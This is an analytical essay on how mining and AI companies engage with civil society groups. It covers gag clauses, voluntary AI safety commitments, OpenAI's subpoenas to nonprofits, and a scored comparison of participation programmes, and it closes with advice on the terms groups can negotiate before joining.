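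The clauses were only one cause. The PKKP's lawyer did not know which minister was responsible or how to apply, and advice about the danger of removing explosives also discouraged an application. An objection several years earlier would have had a much better chance of success, and the clauses may have done more harm then. Donna Meyer, a PKKP director, recalled Yamatji Marlpa telling them that the agreement prevented them from raising the matter even with Rio Tinto. That may have been a misreading of the agreement. But people are likely to say less than a contract permits if they cannot easily check its 740 pages and fear the consequences of a mistake.

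The Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia's interim report, *Never Again* (2020), blamed the destruction on Rio Tinto's priorities, a state law that made it legal, and agreements that stopped the PKKP from contesting the company's decisions. The committee found that mining companies in effect offered such agreements on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and that most contained gag clauses. BusinessLIVE's *Australian Aborigines face off with miners BHP and Rio Tinto* (2020) reports that the Banjima people had complained of similar clauses covering land where the two companies mine. The committee's final report recommended a federal ban on clauses that stop traditional owners from seeking protection under federal law.

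Three senior executives lost their jobs, and Rio Tinto and other Pilbara miners pledged to stop enforcing gag clauses (The New Daily's *Inquiry into Juukan Gorge destruction calls for heritage overhaul* (2021)). The Western Australian Government's *Aboriginal cultural heritage legislation amended* announces that state law now prohibits these clauses. However, Allens' *Repeal of the Aboriginal Cultural Heritage Act 2021* (2023), written for the law firm's clients, explains that the law cancels only clauses that keep native title parties out of the state's permit process or its reviews. The ban usefully covers old agreements as well as new ones, but a clause against criticising a company in a newspaper could apparently survive.

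In 2025 the PKKP signed a new agreement with Rio Tinto covering all its iron ore operations on their land. According to the PKKP Aboriginal Corporation's *PKKP AND RIO TINTO SIGN LANDMARK AGREEMENT* (2025), the two sides will work together from before exploration until a mine closes, and will exclude important sites from the plans before the company tells investors how much ore it can dig. The agreement includes the principle of free, prior and informed consent, and rules on buffers around sites.

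Burchell Hayes, a PKKP leader, said at the signing that relationships, not regulation, will protect PKKP heritage. He has reason to think so, because the law did little to protect the shelters. But former insiders told the inquiry that Rio Tinto had a respected system for working with communities until 2016, when a restructuring moved much of that work to staff with backgrounds in public relations. The agreement may matter most if the company reorganises again and the people who rebuilt the relationship leave.

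### Who could sue an AI company over a broken promise

Developers have made few promises that outsiders can enforce in court, apart from data centre benefit agreements and the attorneys general's terms for OpenAI's restructuring. Their best-known promises were eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure what outsiders could verify, which may be less than what the companies did, since a company with excellent security might have chosen not to describe it.

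At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, that would state what level of risk was intolerable. METR counted 12 companies with published policies by March 2025. One was xAI, which had published only a draft and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline too. The Midas Project, a small charity that monitors AI companies, drew attention to this in May, and xAI published the final version in August. Publicity of this kind is often the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, so enforcement depends on critics who track deadlines.

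A company can also change a promise before it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a commitment to hold back more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping alone while its competitors carried on would not make the world safer. That is a serious argument, but it applied just as much when Anthropic made the commitment. Nobody outside the company had a contract that would have let them challenge the change in court.

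California has since turned some of these promises into legal duties. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. Within weeks, a charity called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model and that its wording was ambiguous. Vague promises therefore cause the same trouble under a statute as in a mining agreement. The charity could publish its reading of the framework but could not ask a judge to settle the dispute.

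The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice. Shareholders can sue if a false statement about safety misled them and cost them money, and some customers could make a similar claim. A charity or union that only heard a promise at a meeting can't use any of these routes.

### OpenAI's terms for departing staff

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and said that doing so put about 85% of his family's wealth at risk.

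Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. He said that the clause should not have existed and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. The press coverage almost certainly caused this change, given how quickly it followed.

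Altman's point about the shares is a weak defence, because a threat that keeps people quiet never has to be carried out. The secrecy also kept readers from knowing whether former employees were satisfied or frightened. The withdrawal left confidentiality rules in place, which were at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in 2026.

### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

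Legal costs can ruin a charity. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, counted 355 legal actions between 2015 and 2021 that it judged to be attempts by businesses to silence critics. Mining accounted for more of them than any other industry. EarthRights International, a legal charity, counted 152 cases over a decade in which American fossil fuel companies used lawsuits, subpoenas or similar methods against critics. Both organisations oppose such tactics and decided for themselves which cases to include, so a company's lawyers would dispute some of them. In March 2025 a jury in North Dakota ordered Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million to the pipeline company Energy Transfer over the Standing Rock protests, though the judge later cut this by about half.

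In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and OpenAI did not sue the nonprofits for damages. Six of them had no part in Musk's case. The seventh, Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, had only filed a brief supporting some of his arguments (Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*).

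Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests to Encode. Several concerned possible money from Musk or coordination with him. Others went much further:

- Every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates.
- All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and any change to it.
- All documents and communications about SB 53, which Encode was supporting in the legislature at the time.

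A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, during dinner. Calvin said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of a bill it disliked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, got two subpoenas, one for the charity and one for himself. The charity had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Johnston said complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the charity had talked to about the restructuring.

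Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had sided with Musk and whether they were coordinating with him. He pointed out that a group that files a brief in a lawsuit can expect questions, that lawyers normally ask for a lot and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Musk was trying to stop the restructuring and had bid for the company, so the requests about him are understandable. The request for everything about SB 53 is much harder to explain. Negotiating it down can take up much of a three-person charity's time, even if it may be routine for OpenAI's lawyers.

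Insurers also refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena, and Johnston suggested that making a group uninsurable is another way to restrict its speech (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). The charity had this problem whether or not OpenAI foresaw it.

Some people close to OpenAI objected to the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Robert Ross, who had served on the commission OpenAI convened, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas were "distressing".

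The dispute ended without a ruling on whether the requests to Encode were proper. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never answered its objection. In October 2025 Kwon wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. By then SB 53 had become law. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reports that Musk's lawsuit was still heading for trial the following April.

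### What the subpoenas suggest about invited groups

A charity that attends a company's listening session can see what happened to charities that criticised the company from outside. If it expects trouble, it may keep its objections to itself, which looks like approval. Suppose that 20 groups attend the meetings and eight conclude that the company ignored them. If all eight feel free to speak, the public hears that 40% of the groups were dissatisfied. If six of them stay quiet, the public hears from only two and may assume that 90% were content. Praise from the groups is therefore weaker evidence when criticism seems risky, even if the praise is sincere.

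OpenAI held listening sessions about its restructuring around the time it sent the subpoenas. Johnston complained that the company boasted of hearing from civil society and then sent legal demands about an open letter that many of the same organisations had signed.

There are good reasons to draw only limited conclusions from this. Litigators defending a company against a billionaire may never speak to the staff who arrange its meetings with civil society. A company also has more reason to be polite to the groups it invites than to others, because it wants their approval. And OpenAI's conduct is little evidence of how Anthropic behaves. Anthropic kept working with METR after METR criticised one of its reports.

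The best evidence against the inference is a $450,000 grant from OpenAI's foundation to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition that opposed the restructuring. PICO's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant added no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to any American charity, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. OpenAI's lawyers had subpoenaed another member, the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI therefore treated two of its critics very differently, and neither could have known in advance which treatment to expect.

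## Rating the developers' programmes and negotiating better terms

Before accepting a developer's invitation, a charity can find out what the programme lets outsiders do and compare it with others, even though the charity cannot predict how the developer will treat it. Meta's and Google DeepMind's programmes work differently from OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's talks.

### Meta's Community Forums

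Since 2022 Meta has asked members of the public to discuss its products. Meta picks the subject, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps recruit a representative sample from each country. Participants read background material, talk in groups of eight to ten on an AI-moderated platform, question experts, and give their views before and after. Stanford publishes the results, and Meta promises to post updates on what it did with them. The forums address much of Arnstein's complaint about surveys, although Meta helps write the background material.

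In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in a community forum run by Meta. A few months later, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its decisions. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reported the results in April 2024. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta says the forum influenced its notices telling users about AI features, its strategy on what chatbots remember, and a more neutral default style for AI agents.

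Meta does not say what it had planned before the forum, so outsiders cannot tell how much the forum changed those plans. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it, but Meta probably wanted to do that anyway, because it makes its money from knowing its users. The neutral default is a more promising example of constraint, since a livelier chatbot might have kept people talking for longer.

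A second forum on chatbots followed in October 2024, with 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Stanford announced that Meta would share more about how it acted on results and that the lab would hold calls with past participants. But in March 2026, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* still listed only participants' views and mentioned no decision that had changed.

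The same is true of Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, though that forum was only four months old at the time. Microsoft, PayPal and other companies took part. The 503 participants were wary of letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks, but more willing if a person gave final approval. Anyone can check whether Meta's agents require a person's approval before making a payment. In another forum that month, Meta asked 550 people who should decide the rules for wearable devices. That question is about power, and Meta's response will be worth watching if participants say someone else should decide.

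According to *Constraining Participation* (2024), such deliberations may affect how companies make decisions about their models but do not significantly change the balance of power between the public and the platforms. Nothing Meta has published about its forums contradicts this.

### Google DeepMind's work on participation

Google DeepMind and the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, began a series of civil society roundtables in 2022. The company says policymakers often ask for its recommendations, including on subjects it knows less well, such as jobs and historically excluded groups. The roundtables may therefore have affected its advice to governments more than its products. One of them led to a working group, which had met twice when the company reported on the series. Nolan and Foley, who work on public engagement at Google DeepMind, planned more conversations and working groups.

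The company's newer work tests whether AI agents can stand in for people who have no time to attend. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities using three methods. Each person joined a discussion with AI agents, let an agent interview them and then speak for them, and gave an interview to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking in person, and 82% of the gap in fairness.

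Some agents had more influence than others. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent got more of what its user wanted if the user told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its demands in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four rival models. Participants who are good at instructing agents, or whose agents run on better models, would therefore have an advantage.

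In an earlier part of the study, agents drafted general policy statements, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get real disagreement, the researchers had to switch to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. A company that asks the public to comment on broad principles may get the same easy agreement.

Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents cautiously, to amplify human input rather than replace it. They also suggest that agents could discuss private information that companies cannot readily share. People would then have to trust an agent, possibly running on the company's own system, to argue well about facts it could not pass on to them. The study tested a method, and no Google decision depended on the result.

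### The scores

In the table below, a programme scores 2 on a question if it passes, 1 if it partly passes and 0 if it fails. It also scores 0 if there is no public evidence, because a group deciding whether to join cannot rely on something it cannot see. The last question covers both enforceable promises and freedom to criticise, and its score is the lower of the two. The last two rows, on Ekati's monitor and on Peru's consultation over the Lot 192 oil field, are for comparison.

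| Programme | Decision open? | Traceable change? | Who can refuse? | Who pays? | Who checks? | Promises enforceable, critics free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public survey | 1: wording open, hard rules mostly closed | 2: one rule reworded | 0: nobody outside | 0: OpenAI | 1: OpenAI, but it published enough to check | 0: nothing to enforce |
| OpenAI's well-being council | 1: erotic mode announced but reversible | 1: effect on erotic mode unclear | 0: advice only | 0: no independent money known | 0: OpenAI | 0: nothing to enforce |
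| OpenAI's community fund | 0: no company decision on offer | 1: advisers proposed the fund | 0: nobody outside | 1: unrestricted grants, but the foundation picks recipients | 0: the foundation | 0: nothing to enforce |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 1: the model's character, not whether to build it | 1: an experiment, no known product change | 0: nobody outside | 0: no independent money known | 0: Anthropic | 0: nothing to enforce |
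| Anthropic's evaluator access | 1: METR comments on draft reports, not on release decisions | 2: corrected risk reports | 0: METR cannot stop a release | 2: METR's donors | 1: METR, but Anthropic can redact | 0: no public contract |
| Meta's Community Forums | 1: broad questions, no dated decision | 1: effects claimed without a baseline | 0: nobody outside | 0: Meta | 1: Stanford publishes views, Meta reports effects | 0: nothing to enforce |
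| Google DeepMind's participation work | 0: no named decision | 0: none shown | 0: nobody outside | 0: no independent money known | 0: Google DeepMind | 0: nothing to enforce |
| Lancaster's data centre agreement | 1: terms open, but residents saw them late | 2: signed limit on water use | 1: the city can ask a court to close a site | 1: owners must pay into two funds | 1: the city, no separate monitor known | 2: the city can sue |
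| Ekati's monitor | 2: comments come before licence decisions | 1: new incinerators, several causes | 1: a water board can set limits | 2: the company must pay | 2: the Agency | 2: binding agreement, free publication |
| Peru's Lot 192 consultation | 1: new contract open, oil field already there | 1: agreement with some federations | 0: the state went ahead | 0: no independent money known | 1: communities documented pollution | 1: agreements bind the state, if it makes them |

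There are two simple ways to turn each row into one number:

| Programme | Sum of scores (out of 12) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ekati's monitor | 10 | 1 |
| Lancaster's agreement | 8 | 1 |
| Anthropic's evaluator access | 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI's survey | 4 | 0 |
| Peru's Lot 192 consultation | 4 | 0 |
| Meta's forums | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI's council | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI's community fund | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 2 | 0 |
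| Google DeepMind's work | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's evaluator access ranks third by total score but ties for last by lowest score. If Anthropic let METR comment before every release and gave up its right to redact, the total would rise from 6 to 8, the same as Lancaster's. METR would know far more than Lancaster's officials do and could make it public. But the lowest score would stay at 0, because Anthropic could still release the model even if METR objected.

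A high score elsewhere cannot make up for a zero on refusal and enforcement, because the company can still choose to put up with the criticism. Suppose following a group's advice would cost a company 50, and ignoring it would cost 10 in bad publicity. With more money and a better monitor, the group might raise the cost of bad publicity to 25, but the company would still ignore the advice. If the group could refuse, the company would have to win its agreement. If the company had signed a promise to follow the advice, with a penalty of 60 for breaking it, keeping the promise would be cheaper.

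Publicity sometimes harms a developer enough to make it change its behaviour, as it did with OpenAI's terms for departing staff. But a group can't know in advance whether its complaint will get that much attention.

The lowest score is also a crude measure, because it rates OpenAI's survey, which changed a rule, the same as Google DeepMind's research, which was not designed to change one. The sum is a better guide to what a group might learn or influence, while the lowest score is a better guide to whether the company can ignore the group when following its advice would be expensive.

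### Which scores are open to dispute

Several scores depend on documents that outsiders have not seen or compared:

- OpenAI's survey would drop to 1 for traceable change if its sentence on political persuasion is missing from the October 2026 Model Spec. The dated versions would settle this.
- OpenAI's council could rise to 2 or fall to 0 on the same question, depending on the company's internal messages about the erotic mode.
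- Meta's forums could also move either way. A product plan from before October 2023 would show whether Meta had already chosen the neutral default.
- Anthropic's evaluator access would gain a point or two on the last question if METR has a contract that lets it enforce its right to publish.
- Google DeepMind would no longer have a row of zeros if it published a product decision that a roundtable had changed.
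- Lancaster would get 2 on refusal if the zoning file showed that the city could lawfully have turned the data centres down.

Changes of this size could easily reorder the programmes that scored 2 or 3, so their order means little. But none of these documents would raise any developer programme's lowest score, which for all seven is a zero on refusal.

### What happened when Discord tried a better process

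The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the legal rights of civil society, has written the most practical guide to running these programmes well. Its *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) draws on input from more than 300 people and groups. It calls for a purpose beyond the company's own interests, a process that participants can trust, and a visible effect on decisions. Under the framework, companies should state in advance what they cannot change, pay participants, log changes and explain why they rejected a suggestion. It also lists the ability to refuse or dispute as a requirement of engagement. The framework is written mainly for organisers, but civil society groups can use it to decide whether to take part.

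ECNL tested the framework with Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Discord's engineers were building AI models to detect bullying and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. Between June 2024 and February 2025, digital rights experts, campaigners and young people met the company online and at events in Amsterdam, Lisbon, San Francisco and Taipei. According to ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025), two foundations paid for ECNL's own work, while Discord covered travel, venues and payments to participants. ECNL dealt with engineers and product staff as well as the policy department, and got involved while Discord was still deciding what to build.

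These were good conditions, but there is little evidence that the trial changed Discord's products. ECNL reports that its input influenced several product areas but does not name a specific change. In *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, Discord describes what it learned, for example that friendly banter between players can look like abuse to an outsider, and says it was still reviewing the findings. Discord had set up a team in 2024 to bring outside feedback into its AI work early, but does not attribute this to the trial. The clearest result was that ECNL revised its own framework.

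ECNL acknowledges that it could only make recommendations and that the trial was not an audit. It promised to watch what Discord did with the feedback, and Discord promised to report on product changes, so a later report could still show more. ECNL says it cannot work with many AI developers because it believes they could not or would not engage meaningfully, so Discord was one of the more willing companies.

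A second trial, with the City of Amsterdam, had clearer results. The city was developing a "scan bike", which uses a camera and AI to recognise objects in the street. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes a survey of 862 residents, a focus group of about 40, and a panel of 15 that included critics of the technology. The city set aside €30,000 for this, and its public tender required AI suppliers to help residents give their views. The city then changed how long it kept data and when, where and how often it scanned. It also followed the panel's recommendation to add lights and stickers so that people could recognise the bikes.

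Some members of the focus group asked whether the city should be scanning the streets at all. The project team let them argue the point, but the city went ahead with the scanning. Like the Guaraní in Bolivia, the residents influenced how a project worked but did not get to decide whether it happened.

### What to ask for before joining

A group has the most leverage before the company announces that the group is taking part, because the company wants to use the group's name. The group should settle six terms in writing before that announcement, preferably together with other invited groups so that the company cannot pick the least demanding one.

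| Ask for | Fallback | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision that is still open, and the date when the company will make it | A written list of what the company will not change | The company announces its plan first, or discusses only the wording |
| A written reply to each recommendation, with reasons | One public reply to all the groups by a fixed date | The company thanks everyone and publishes a list of "themes" |
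| Freedom to publish the group's requests and its opinion of the replies | Secrecy for listed items only, with an end date | Staff ask to approve statements, or call whole meetings confidential |
| Money through a third party that chooses the recipients | Expenses and a fixed daily fee, which the group discloses | Renewal becomes uncertain after the group criticises the company |
| Access by right to listed documents and staff | A public list of what the company refused to show | Answers come only from the press office, or after the decision |
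| A stated ground for leaving | A date on which the group must decide again whether to stay | The group keeps postponing its own deadline |

The open decision comes first because the other terms are worth little without it. A company can pay groups well and answer them politely about a matter it settled months ago. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes participation as three steps: people first need information, then a chance to agree or refuse, and only then can they shape the result. On this view, a group that joins without knowing the company's plans has not really agreed to anything.

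Written replies take little effort for a company that intends to listen, so refusing to give them suggests that it doesn't. The owner of the Ekati mine is required to give them, and Amsterdam's team sent residents a summary of each meeting explaining how their input had changed the design or why it had not.

The right to publish should cover the group's own record of disagreement, because a company's summary can hide that disagreement without saying anything false. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, reports on a workshop in Montreal where residents compared pictures of public spaces from two versions of an AI model, the original and a new one that researchers had trained on local people's preferences. Residents preferred the new version in 700 judgments and the original in 300, and had no preference in 1,100. A company could truthfully announce that residents chose the new version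 in 70% of the judgments where they had a preference, and leave out that they had no preference in more than half of all judgments.

Splitting the funding between foundations and the company, as in the Discord trial, is a reasonable compromise for groups that cannot find a pooled fund. But a tenants' association without a sponsor will probably have to accept the fixed daily fee or not take part.

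Access is the hardest term to win. Even METR, which has far more expertise than most charities, has it only as long as Anthropic agrees. A small group should ask for a few documents that matter to the named decision, because a promise of "full transparency" is too vague to enforce and a staff of three could not read everything the company disclosed.

The condition for leaving should be an event anyone could recognise, such as "the company launches the product before it replies to us". Groups find it hard to leave once they have friends at the company and have told their members that progress is near. A written condition would have forced Partnership Africa Canada to discuss earlier whether to leave the Kimberley Process, although it would not have settled when to stop hoping for reform.

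If the company refuses all six terms, the group can still offer a single meeting without publicity. The group may learn something, and the company gets advice but no endorsement.

### Joining, staying outside or dividing the work

The best reason to join a programme is to influence details that outsiders hear about too late, as Amsterdam's panel did with the scan bikes. Participants also learn which staff are sympathetic and which objections the company takes seriously. For a group that wants to improve a safety feature for teenagers, this access may matter more than a veto.

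Staying outside a developer's programme makes more sense for a group that opposes the product or wants public bodies, rather than companies, to make the decisions. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's public constitution experiment proved that public input works, and that public institutions should now have the authority to govern AI. A group that holds this view may weaken its case by sitting on a company's council.

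It also avoids gradually coming to see the problem as the company does. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about how companies influence American officials. Experts brought up agenda-setting in 15 of 17 interviews, and in seven they described officials deferring to the industry's high status. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. A small charity that depends on a company for information is probably at least as easy to influence as an official.

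Some outside groups have more leverage than any group that developers invite to consult. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that limits how studios can use it and that their union can enforce. They could do this because the studios needed their work, whereas most charities have nothing comparable to withhold.

Groups can also divide the work, with some joining a company's programme and others campaigning from outside. Suppose the campaigners can impose a cost of 30 on a company that ignores them, but the change they demand would cost it 50, so it refuses. A group inside the programme learns that a different safeguard would deal with most of the harm for 25. That group can impose a cost of only 10 on its own, so the company ignores it too. If the campaigners back the cheaper safeguard, the company does better to accept it, at a cost of 25, than to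 refuse and face a cost of 30. Something like this may have happened with California's child safety law, which ended up stronger than the deal between OpenAI and Common Sense Media.

But Common Sense Media and its critics had not planned this. Groups that want to divide the work should agree beforehand what the insiders may concede and what they will report back, and that the insiders won't claim to speak for anyone outside. Confidentiality rules can make this impossible, which is another reason to limit them before joining. The company may also praise the insiders as reasonable and dismiss the rest as extremists. The insiders can make that harder by saying publicly at the start that they want the outside groups to keep up the pressure.
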